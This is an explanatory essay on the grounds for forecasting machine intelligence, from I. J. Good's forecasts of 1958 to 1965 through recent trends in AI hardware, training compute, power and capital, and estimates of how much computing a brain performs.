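# Grounds for forecasting success in building machine intelligence

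## The claim that thinking machines will be built, and the reasons given around 1960

Machine intelligence is the ability of a machine to do the range of intellectual work that people do. Speculation about it is very old, but it became a research subject only in the 1950s, when laboratories first had general-purpose electronic computers to experiment on. By 1960 programs could do little more than play draughts and prove elementary theorems in logic and geometry. Still, some researchers argued that machines with something like the full human range of abilities would follow, and a few predicted a year.

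In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the British statistician Irving John Good recalled that most scientists of about 1950 denied that intelligent machinery was feasible. Speakers at computing symposia liked to repeat that a computer does only what its programmer tells it to do, but Good thought this cliché was becoming less convincing. One of his examples was a program's proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle AOB are equal. The program compared triangle AOB with triangle BOA, which is the same triangle with its vertices in reverse order. Since OA equals OB, OB equals OA, and the angle between them is the same, the two triangles are congruent and the base angles are equal. Good wrote that some proofs produced by computer were better than the programmers would have found for themselves.

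People who expected success gave many reasons, four of which concern us here. They argued that computing hardware keeps improving and that machines will help to design their successors. They also argued that statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that treats very large numbers of interacting parts, can describe large networks, and that designers can use the statistical theory of experimental design to find good machines in few trials. The strength of each reason depends on the claim it is meant to support.

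### Possible, eventual, dated

Somebody who says that thinking machines are coming may mean only that they are possible, that no law of nature and no limit of engineering stands in the way. Or the claim may be that people will in fact build one, some day. Or that they will do so by a stated year. Success by 1978 entails success at some time, and success at some time entails that success was possible, so the probabilities can only rise from left to right:

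P(success by year T) ≤ P(success at some time) ≤ P(success is possible)

A reason to think machine intelligence is possible may give no indication of when it will be built. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), the printed text of a lecture, contains a reason of this kind. Several designers of the 1950s wanted to wire artificial neurons together at random, and Good argued in favour that a random network, if it is large enough, "will contain every network that will ever be required". If he was right, and if some network of these units can think, then a large enough random network will contain one that thinks, and machine intelligence is possible. But the argument doesn't specify how large the network must be. It also includes no procedure for finding the right circuit, and no cost or speed for the search. It would have been just as sound in 1858, so it can't be used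 to forecast a date.

Even if a thinking machine is possible, it will be built only if somebody wants it and pays for it. In *Time Is*, Campaigne (1964), a US government computing specialist, appealed to pride. He said that "If a thinking machine can be built, then it must be done", for the same reason that people had to climb Everest and reach the poles. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good calculated that simulating every neuron of a brain at ten dollars apiece would cost about a hundred billion dollars. He cited an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested, not altogether in jest, that a machine cleverer than any person might be worth a million times as much as Keynes. Yet he doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of Keynes's estimated value, and thought even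 that sum might be hard to raise "without first building the machine".

Others in the period combined the claims. John D. Williams was a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force. *Time* reported that he told a meeting of mathematics teachers in Arizona that machines "can and probably will" become more intelligent than man. "Can" claims possibility and "probably will" claims eventual success, but the phrase gives no year. Williams also wrote a RAND paper, *Toward Intelligent Machines*, dated 29 December 1960. Three months earlier RAND had issued Paul Armer's *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines*, which the trade magazine *Datamation* carried in March 1963. Both papers appear in the six-page bibliography that Campaigne attached to his talk and that Ptak (2011) reprints. Armer's title suggests that people were still debating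 whether to take such machines seriously.

### Good's three forecasts

Good committed himself further than most. He gave his lecture on 17 December 1958 at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, and IBM printed it the following June. Much of it deals with the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons devised by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. In a perceptron, a mosaic of sensory points feeds a layer of units through random connections, and those units drive the responses. A unit gains influence when it has contributed to a response that the experimenter rewards. Good was polite about the aim but rather critical of the results. He said that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and as experimental evidence he mentioned "a rumour" that the device could tell squares from circles.

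The forecast comes near the end, where Good asks how much it is worth spending on artificial brains. His guess for the time needed to develop "a really useful" one was 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, if anyone did it within the next hundred years. That condition he thought "odds on", meaning likelier than not. The arithmetic is short:

20 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 13.3 years, which leads to the spring of 1972

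20 × 1.5 = 30 years, which leads to the end of 1988

So the range runs from about 1972 to about 1989. It extends ten years after Good's central guess but less than seven years before it, because he multiplied and divided rather than adding and subtracting.

This forecast has two parts. The range of dates is conditional on success by 2058, and Good did not say how likely he thought it was that the date would fall inside the range. If, for illustration, "odds on" means a 60 per cent chance of success by 2058, and two thirds of that chance falls between 1972 and 1989, then the probability of success in those years is 0.6 × 2/3, or 40 per cent. Somebody could therefore hold exactly Good's view and still think that success would probably not come between those dates.

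The same numbers also imply a 10 per cent chance of success between 1989 and 2058 and a 40 per cent chance of no success by 2058. Anyone who accepted them and reached 1989 without a machine would therefore have to put the chance of success by 2058 at 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 20 per cent. The forecast amounts to "fairly soon, or else probably not for a long time", which is much more specific than plain optimism.

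Good gave several reasons to expect success. He expected that within ten years electronic units might work more reliably than neurons and perhaps a million times as fast, and that very small and inexpensive units would exist. He added that natural evolution is "extremely wasteful and blind", whereas people can direct artificial selection intelligently. Programs on ordinary computers had already had limited success. People can also examine their own conscious thought by introspection, which gives the designer of a brain a source of information that a chemist trying to make life does not have.

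Good weighed this against the number of neurons in the human cortex, about five billion by the estimate he used. He remarked in passing that the chimpanzee has almost as many. He drew no conclusion from this, but it suggests that a level of intelligence is hard to infer from a count of components, since two brains with nearly the same count differ so much in what they can do. He also conceded that evolution, blind or not, had been at work for a very long time and over a wide area.

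Four years later, in his 1962 essay, Good still guessed 1978, "for what it is worth", which is 20 years after December 1958. But the earlier lecture had put the dates on a useful artificial brain, and the guess was now for machines that would take on the hardest problems of science and set off an explosive development in it. His reasons had changed too. He wrote that better computers and better programming were both speeding up the work, "especially the latter", since programmers could now modify a program in minutes instead of weeks.

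He added an argument from the history of evolution. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only about a million passed in human form, so the main difficulty should lie in building something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Going from there to a baby would take many times the expense, and going from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton only a small percentage more. This assumes that the time evolution took over a stage measures how hard that stage is for an engineer. It may not, because evolution was not directed at producing Newton, and the time it took may have depended more on what helped survival than on what was difficult.

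Good allowed that he could be wrong and that machines might have a ceiling, in which case people would have to settle for machines "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information. He thought it more likely than not that no such ceiling exists. He kept this judgement about whether thinking machines are possible separate from the question of when they would be built.

The 1965 monograph raised the target again, to an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In his conclusions he judged it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. This forecast is bolder than the lecture's, though its wording sounds more cautious than "1978". It gives the same better-than-even odds, but it moves the deadline from 2058 to 2000 and requires the machine to surpass everyone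 at every intellectual activity.

### The form of the arguments

None of the four reasons starts from a fact about intelligence. One starts from the falling price of transistors, for example, and another from a statistician finding a good setting of ten variables in thirty trials. Each argument therefore needs a bridge premise, a further claim that connects the trend or method to the ability to think. The table gives all four arguments with their bridge premises, stated as strongly as they would need to be to support a forecast of success.

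| Ground | Trend or method | Bridge premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Computers become faster, smaller and cheaper | More computing yields more ability, all the way up to the human range | Continued growth in computing brings machine intelligence |
| Machines as designers | Machines do a growing part of the work of designing machines | Each improvement makes the next one easier by more than the remaining problems get harder | Progress feeds on itself until it reaches the human range |
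| Statistical mechanics | Physicists predict the bulk behaviour of very many interacting parts from a few quantities | Intelligence is a bulk property of large networks, and those few quantities govern it | Designers can work out which large networks will think without tracing every connection |
| Experimental design | Statisticians find good settings of many variables in few trials | Some setting within the family of machines on trial gives intelligence, and affordable trials point towards it | Designers can find a thinking machine with the trials they can pay for |

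The hardware argument is the easiest to find in the period. Good told his IBM audience that scientists had begun to suspect that robots were feasible more because electronics handles information rapidly and reliably than because any program yet came close to thinking. Conant (1972) later argued more directly in *Synergy and Artificial Intelligence*, a Los Alamos laboratory report, that hardware had developed so rapidly that a high-level artificial intelligence might be feasible within the next few decades.

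Nobody in these texts disputed the trend, but the bridge premise was open to dispute, and Campaigne supplied material for both sides. After a calculation about chess, he wrote that "speed by itself will not do much" and that the work needed better software. Yet his favourite comparison was with flight. Centuries of imitating birds had failed, and flight became possible through the propeller and the internal combustion engine, which came from people more interested in engines than in birds. The analogy strongly supports the hardware argument, because progress in a component made for other purposes turned an old dream into an engineering problem. It does not settle whether computing speed is the decisive advance, as the engine was for flight, or only a minor improvement, like lighter canvas.

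Good argued briefly in the 1958 lecture that once a machine is good enough, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people can set it to designing a better one, and that what he later named an intelligence explosion follows. As he stated it, this is mostly a reason to expect rapid progress after success, because the machine has to be "good enough" before the process starts. It is a reason to expect success only if much weaker machines already help with design. There was a little evidence that they did, since Campaigne's list of things programs had done by 1964 includes designing motors.

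Explicit references to statistical mechanics are harder to find, but something close to its bridge premise was in circulation. Good noted that removing part of the human cortex may have little noticeable effect, though it tends to lower general intelligence, and took this as support for the idea that the brain's action is partly statistical. He also pointed out that even identical twins have different fingerprints. The cortex is far more complicated than a fingerprint, so its local wiring at birth must be largely random. If that is right, a theory of the brain will have to describe averages over many neurons, much as a theory of gases describes averages over many molecules. *Design principles for an intelligent machine* (Maron, 1962), another RAND paper, applied statistical theory to networks, though not in a way close to physics. It used the calculus of probability to justify a way of organising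 neuron-like elements so that the network learns to predict.

The texts of this period describe the problem that experimental design addresses more clearly than they describe the method. Good warned in 1958 that if designers left everything to simulation, the amount of experimentation "could be very large", and that any correct theorem would reduce it. In the opening pages of his 1965 monograph, he expected an artificial neural network to handle most questions of meaning by itself, provided that its designers chose the parameters correctly. They would do this by successive approximation, using speculation, theory and experiment. He did not estimate there how many rounds this would take. The number would depend heavily on having a method for getting the most out of each trial.

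Neither Good's lecture nor his 1962 essay nor Campaigne's talk sets out all four grounds together. The lecture comes closest. It includes fast hardware, machines that design machines and a hope for statistical theorems, with intelligent selection roughly in place of experimental design. Otherwise, the grounds are scattered across the writing of the period.

### When a reason counts as evidence

A trend can be perfectly real and still be poor evidence. What matters is whether one would have seen the same trend anyway. Evidence favours success only if it is likelier when success is coming than when it is not, and Bayes' theorem states by how much:

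odds after = odds before × P(evidence | success is coming) ÷ P(evidence | success is not coming)

Good called the logarithm of that last ratio the weight of evidence. He held that a rational person considers both the initial probability and the weight of evidence in every practical inference, and he wrote in the 1965 monograph that only a minority of statisticians yet shared this view.

Take the fact that computers became faster during the 1950s, and suppose somebody starts at even odds on eventual success. If success is coming, faster computers are nearly certain, say 95 per cent. But banks, the armed forces and physicists wanted faster computers for reasons of their own, so the same speed-up would be very likely in a world where machine intelligence never arrives, say 90 per cent. The ratio is about 1.06, and the even odds become 51 per cent. (These figures are again only illustrations.)

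Marvin Minsky of MIT had listed five operations that any thinking machine must perform: search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. Campaigne found respectable demonstrations of all but induction, the step from a sample to a model of the world. A single laboratory demonstration of induction in 1964 would have been stronger evidence that thinking machines would be built than a decade of faster circuits. An observer might have put the chance of such a result at 50 per cent if thinking machines were going to be built and 10 per cent if they were not. That ratio of 5 would have raised the probability of success from 50 to 83 per cent.

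The ratio also depends on which claim is being tested. The speed of hardware growth hardly matters for eventual success, since slow growth would only delay it, but it may matter a lot for success by 1978. If a shortage of computing is holding the work up, slow growth would leave almost no chance of meeting that date, and news of fast growth rules out that possibility. The random network showed that evidence can support the claim that success is possible without supporting the date. Evidence of fast hardware growth can support the date more than the possibility, but only for someone who already accepts the bridge premise.

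## The growth of computing hardware and how far it can be projected

The hardware argument starts from the trend of computers becoming faster, smaller and cheaper. At least four quantities can describe this trend, and they grow at very different rates. A forecaster who uses the growth rate of one to project another can be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred thousand within a decade.

### Four trends that go by one name

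Moore's law concerns the number of transistors on a chip. In 1965, a year after Campaigne's talk, Gordon Moore of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor observed that the most economical number of components per chip had been doubling about every year. He expected this to continue for ten years, and in 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. The pace has since slowed further. In the online discussion of Vladimir Nesov's essay *Slowdown After 2028*, two participants gave informal estimates. One thought transistor density, the number per unit of area, was growing by a factor of about 1.25 a year, and the other thought the number per chip had mostly stopped growing.

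Buyers care more about price-performance, the FLOP/s they get for a dollar. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and FLOP/s is the number a machine performs each second.) Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps databases on AI hardware, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 per cent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. Its 90 per cent interval is 36 to 66 per cent. Three years is a short period for judging a trend, and most of the gain came at once, when buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. But Epoch AI also compares two Nvidia chips nine years apart. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys 37 times as much, which is also a gain of 49 per cent a year. The performance figures are peak speeds from specification sheets, and real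 programs run slower.

A third quantity is the size of the largest installations, which Epoch AI measures in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that most AI companies were buying in 2023. The record for a single data centre rose from 80,000 in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, and Epoch AI puts the doubling time at seven months. By November 2026 its *Trends in AI* listed SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis at 1.5 million. From 2019 to 2025, the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled about every nine months.

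Training compute, the total FLOP used to train a model, has grown fastest. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 5 times a year since 2020 for frontier language models, the largest of their time, with a 90 per cent interval from 4 to 6. Figures for single models are rougher. OpenAI did not publish the details of GPT-4, as Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* noted, and outsiders estimate that its training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵, and xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took roughly 3 × 10²⁶ each. In 2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and Grok 4 in July 2025, so the record rose 25-fold in 28 months, or about 4 times a year, which is the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. Growth may have slowed, or companies may disclose too little for outsiders to spot a larger run.

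| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of chip area | about 1.25× | 3.1 years |
| FLOP/s per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
| Capacity of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | about 3.3× | 7 months |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

### What the growth in training compute is made of

A company that wants a bigger training run can use more chips, use faster chips or run them for longer. Epoch AI fitted a trend to each for the largest models since 2018. The number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of runs by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. Together these imply that training compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, less than the 4.17 that Epoch AI measured directly, because some models lack data on one or more of the three.

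This split says little about money, since a faster chip may also cost more. For a forecast it is more useful to separate cheaper computing, longer runs and higher spending on the hardware in use at any one time. At recent rates:

5 ≈ 1.49 (cheaper computing) × 1.4 (longer runs) × 2.4 (more spending on hardware)

The first two factors are Epoch AI's estimates and the third is the remainder. On a logarithmic scale, where growth rates add, higher spending accounts for a little over half of the growth, cheaper computing for a quarter and longer runs for a fifth. These shares are approximate because the estimates cover slightly different years. A run that lasts 1.4 times as long on 2.4 times as much equipment should cost about 3.4 times as much, which is close to Epoch AI's separate finding that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*,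 Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found a factor of only 2.4 a year from 2016, so spending growth has probably sped up.

Suppose a company now trains with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all three factors hold for four years, the run grows 5⁴ = 625 times, to about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If instead the company never spends more on a run than it does today, a longer run would have to use fewer chips, so the run grows only as computing gets cheaper. After four years it is 1.49⁴ = 4.9 times larger, at about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is roughly the growth that one year brings at present. The discussion of Nesov's essay contains the same calculation with slightly different inputs, in which growth falls from 3.55 times a year to 1.4 once funding stops rising.

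Longer runs will soon stop contributing in any case. A company that starts a run commits itself to the chips and methods of the day, and a rival that starts later can use better ones. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run that must finish on a fixed date and lasts d years achieves an amount proportional to

d × e^(−gd)

which is largest when d = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that price-performance improves 1.35 times a year (its older and lower estimate) and that algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a method needs for a fixed result, improves 3 times. So g = ln(1.35 × 3) ≈ 1.4, and the longest sensible run is about 8.6 months. On trend, runs reach that length around May 2027, though the interval stretches from August 2025 to September 2029. Unless companies then add chips faster, the growth of training compute falls from 5 times a year to about 3.6.

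### Why extrapolation worked for so long

People who extended Moore's line from 1975 made accurate predictions for decades, although no single technology sustained the trend. Engineers changed the type of transistor, then its materials, then its shape, and they printed it with light of ever shorter wavelength. Each technique improved slowly, then fast, then levelled off, and another was usually ready by then. A participant in the discussion of Nesov's essay remarked that it was always hard to predict which technique would sustain the trend next, even while the trend continued. This is a fair reply to the argument that growth must stop because no known technique can sustain it.

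The industry also planned around the trend. From the 1990s until 2016, chip makers and their suppliers published joint roadmaps of what each coming generation of chips would need and when. A maker of lenses or chemicals could therefore invest years ahead and expect its customers to be ready. A chip maker that fell behind schedule had to assume that its rivals would keep to it. The trend was partly the result of a plan that hundreds of firms carried out together, and it depended on whether they could pay for it.

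Forecasters therefore have some justification for projecting price-performance without naming the technique that will improve it. The same is not true of every rising quantity. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes in a second, rose alongside transistor counts for decades, and a forecaster in 2000 had good reason to expect it to keep rising. It levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot, while transistor counts continued to grow.

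The record for spending is also much shorter. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more, but the early models on its list came from university laboratories. Growth from a university's budget to a large company's is weak evidence of whether spending will grow from there to the budget of a state.

The two factors may not be independent either. One participant in the discussion of Nesov's essay objected that chips improve because firms spend exponentially more on research, and that AI chip sales will soon fund most of that research. If spending on AI chips levels off, research budgets may level off too. Price-performance would then improve more slowly, and the figure of 1.49 in the example above would be too high.

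### The limits up to 2030

Epoch AI's August 2024 analysis *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run that each bottleneck would allow by the end of the decade.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Signal delay | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

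The overall estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, with power likely to be the first limit and chips the second. That is 400 times the training compute of Grok 4, an increase that would take 3.7 years if compute grew fivefold a year and 4.3 years if it grew fourfold, reaching the estimate in 2029 in either case.

Chip manufacturing looks adequate until then. Epoch AI's central case required 100 million H100-equivalents for training. The world's stock in January 2026 was just over 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in early 2028, though only part of it will be used for training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, gives a still more optimistic estimate, that chip production could support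 100,000 times GPT-4's training compute by 2030, compared with the 10,000 times implied by the trend.

Sales of AI computing power have grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. If training compute is to grow 5 times a year while training runs lengthen 1.4 times a year, the hardware used for the largest run must grow about 3.6 times a year. That is faster than sales are growing, so the largest run would take a share of the world's chips that doubles about every two years. Companies still have room to increase this share. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. Once the share can rise no further, the hardware used for the largest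 run can grow no faster than the world's stock of AI chips.

A finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips mounted beside the processor, and advanced packaging to join the parts. In 2024 Epoch AI identified these two as the main constraints on expansion at the time. A participant in the discussion of Nesov's essay estimated that AI used only 5 to 10 per cent of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and was taking up spare capacity as fast as memory and packaging allowed. Supply was still growing in 2026, when Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter, about 65 per cent more than in the second. Once the spare capacity is used up, making more chips will require new factories.

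For electric power, Epoch AI started from a known case. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, each of which needs 1,700 watts including cooling and supporting equipment, so the cluster required 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient by 2030, narrower number formats to double that, and runs to last 3 times as long:

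27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts and judges that efforts already under way will probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts. The evidence since 2024 favours this view. In 2024, Epoch AI thought single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts were likely by 2030. In 2026, a site Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle already had about 1.1 gigawatts, at a capital cost of $35 billion. Developers can now build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years.

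Heat is partly the same problem, since nearly all the power that a chip draws leaves it as heat. Chip speed has grown by a factor of about 1.41 a year and operations per watt by only 1.28, so each new chip gives off more heat than the last. A single rack of Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra system will draw 600 kilowatts. Chips are still far from the thermodynamic limit. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit operation, whereas the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹. An operation erases many bits, which raises the minimum, but present chips still use thousands of times more energy than that. At 1.28 times a year, operations per watt would rise by a factor of 140 in twenty years, though silicon transistors may well hit practical limits before then.

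Signal delay matters because training is partly sequential. Each batch of text must pass through the model's layers one after another and then back again before the model's parameters change and the next batch begins. Developers can process bigger batches in parallel, but beyond a critical size each extra example improves the model less. Epoch AI's range for the resulting limit on the size of training runs is far above anything planned for 2030, but efficiency falls much sooner. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that chips begin to stand idle waiting for data at around 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times the training runs of the time. Grok 4 used a twentieth of that compute, and growth of 5 times a year would close the gap in under two years. Faster networks would raise the threshold, but the H100 lowered it because its memory and connections had not kept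 pace with its arithmetic.

### Money, and the case for slowing after 2027

The supply of capital is harder to judge than any of these. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. The largest cloud companies had long paid for new data centres out of their operating cash flow. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed that cash flow in the third quarter. After that, the companies as a group must borrow, draw on savings or sell shares to keep building, and lenders and investors gain more influence over whether the growth continues.

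Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, argues that scaling will probably continue through 2030, while its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that it will slow soon. Investors unsure of their returns prefer to expand in steps and check the result of each, and bigger steps take longer. A company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but a new data centre takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds a year, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

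The two updates conflict less than they seem, because the slowdown applies first to a company's total stock of chips. A company can keep training compute growing for another year or two by using a larger share of that stock for training. The slowdown had not shown up by late 2026. The essay put the growth of OpenAI's compute at about 2.2 times a year, and Epoch AI later put the growth of OpenAI's spending at 3 times a year.

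The philosopher Toby Ord expects a slowdown for another reason. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he points out that steady gains in AI have come from exponentially growing inputs, which cannot grow forever. Developers use compute for pretraining, in which a model learns from text, for reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks with checkable answers, and for inference, which is running the finished model. Ord thinks that pretraining is already becoming less effective at producing useful abilities and that the other two soon will too. He told 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much compute. Developers could scale up reinforcement learning perhaps tenfold before it used as much compute as pretraining, and could afford another tenfold increase after that. He therefore expected "appreciable slowing in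 2027+ rather than 2026", with added compute contributing perhaps half as much to AI progress as before. He allowed that new ways of using compute might take over, as new techniques did under Moore's law.

Most of this concerns what an extra chip achieves, which belongs to the bridge premise. Companies could keep enlarging their clusters while gaining less each time. Ord's argument bears on the supply of hardware because investors will stop paying for it if the results disappoint. OpenAI has given a reason to think they will keep paying. Its two graphs show its compute and its revenue both tripling every year, and it argues that more compute makes better models, which bring in the revenue to pay for more compute. Ord accepts the figures but doubts the explanation. For a tripling of compute to cause a tripling of revenue every year, revenue would have to be almost exactly proportional to compute,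 which would be a fluke in such a messy relationship. He thinks it more likely that growing revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford.

If he is right, hardware growth follows sales growth, and sellers must eventually run out of new customers. Nesov similarly forecasts that without a transformative commercial success by about 2029, training compute will grow three to four times more slowly afterwards. Nobody could test either forecast in 2026.

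### Five, ten and twenty years ahead

Price-performance is the safest of the trends to project. The table shows how much more computing a dollar buys at Epoch AI's recent rate, at its older estimate of 1.35, and at a pessimistic 1.2.

| Years ahead | At 1.2× a year | At 1.35× a year | At 1.49× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 6 | 20 | 54 |
| 20 | 38 | 400 | 2,900 |

Over five years, the three rates give results that differ by a factor of three, and a forecaster can be fairly confident that the outcome will fall within that range. The size of the largest training run is much less certain. If growth slows to between 2.5 and 3.6 times a year, the largest run in 2031 will be 100 to 600 times the size of today's, but if spending stops rising, it will be only about 7 times the size. Construction plans give some support to forecasts for the first year or two. Meta expects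 its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about two and a half times the record of November 2026. That implies a doubling time of about eleven months, up from seven, though companies may yet announce a larger site.

On any ordinary assumptions, training compute cannot keep growing at its present rate of 5 times a year for another ten years. If the cost of the largest site rises 2.4 times a year from the $35 billion of the New Carlisle site, it will pass $1 trillion in 2030 and $200 trillion in 2036, which is more than the whole world produces in a year. Power would become a limit sooner. If training runs can get no longer and chips become 1.28 times as efficient each year, the power needed for a single run would rise 3.9 times a year from 6 gigawatts in 2030. By 2034 it would reach about 1,400 gigawatts, more than the roughly 1,200 that all the power stations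 in the United States can supply together. Growth in compute must therefore slow well before 2036. Projecting the present rate that far assumes that AI has already transformed the economy, which is what the hardware argument is meant to prove.

Estimates of growth after the slowdown are informed guesses. In the discussion of Nesov's essay, two people started from different models, one based on chip supply and the other on available money, and both ended at about 1.55 times a year from 2028 to 2045. They assumed no transformative advance in AI, and Nesov expected a bust in the early 2030s before any steady growth. At that rate, the largest training run would grow about 80-fold in a decade, an increase that takes less than three years at the present rate.

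Only the direction of price-performance can be forecast with reasonable confidence twenty years ahead. One speaker on the Epoch AI podcast said that by 2040 "my forecasting fails". Good's central guess in December 1958 was also twenty years. Hardware kept improving throughout those two decades, but it did so through integrated circuits, which no company had announced when he gave his lecture.

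## How much computing power would be enough

Growing hardware supports a forecast only if somebody can say how much of it is enough. In 1964 Campaigne based his doubts about speed on the game of chess, which people quoted as having 10¹²⁰ positions. Suppose that only a millionth of them matter and that a computer disposes of a million a second:

10¹²⁰ × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁶ per second = 10¹⁰⁸ seconds ≈ 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ years

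Faster machines hardly improve the outlook. If computers became 1.49 times as fast every year, the recent growth rate of computing per dollar, it would take about 580 years before one could go through every possible chess game in a year. The starting figure of 10¹²⁰, which Claude Shannon published in 1950, was too high because it counts possible games. Shannon put the number of positions at about 10⁴³, but going through those would still take 3 × 10²³ years without any increase in speed.

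Campaigne also showed how much a better method can shorten a search. If a problem has six parameters, each with forty possible values, a blind search faces 40⁶ combinations, or about four billion. If an intermediate goal lets the searcher settle three parameters before touching the other three, the work falls to 2 × 40³ = 128,000 trials. Cheaper computing, improving by a factor of 1.49 a year, would take 26 years to match that 32,000-fold reduction. Campaigne added that such goals exist only where the problem has the right structure. If nobody can tell whether the first three values are right until all six are in place, the search still takes about four billion trials.

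Nobody can estimate how much computing power a problem needs without a method for solving it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 while examining around 200 million positions a second. That was a tiny fraction of the possible positions, but it was enough because the program could score a position without playing on to the end. In 1964, nobody had a method for reproducing the full range of human thought, so forecasters turned for an estimate to the brain, which produces thought by some unknown method.

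### Counting the operations in a brain

The philosopher Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, set out the usual calculation for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to thousands of other neurons. It meets each of them at a synapse, where an arriving spike pushes the receiving cell slightly towards firing or away from it. A computer can imitate the push by adding a number, the strength of the synapse, to a running total. An addition is one FLOP, so the estimate is a product of four factors:

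neurons × synapses per neuron × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse

With 100 billion neurons, 10,000 synapses each, one spike a second and one FLOP per spike, this gives

10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 1 × 1 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

Good had rough values for the first two factors in 1965, though he did not multiply them in his opening discussion. He put the cortex at five billion neurons with thousands of synapses each, but he had also heard a speaker give a figure of 300,000 synapses per neuron. At 5,000 per neuron the cortex would have 2.5 × 10¹³ synapses, and at 300,000 it would have sixty times as many. Good expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by 1980. At one synapse per pulse, such a machine would need about seven hours to process all 2.5 × 10¹³ synapses once. Good thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would have to do very many things in parallel.

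He was not certain of this, because neurons are unreliable and much of the brain's activity may be duplication that guards against errors. A computer made of reliable parts might need far fewer operations. The same uncertainty applies to every later estimate.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, avoided synapses altogether. He started from the retina, a piece of the nervous system whose job robot vision programs could roughly do. The optic nerve has a million fibres, each of which reports edges or motion in one patch of the image about ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for one such report:

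10⁶ reports × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), Moravec multiplied his figure for the retina by 100,000, the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's, and got 10¹⁴. He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that his 1988 book had scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. (Carlsmith lists the 1988 estimate as 10¹⁴.) Moravec changed to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. By the 1998 chapter's counts, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons would have given 10¹², a hundredth of his estimate.

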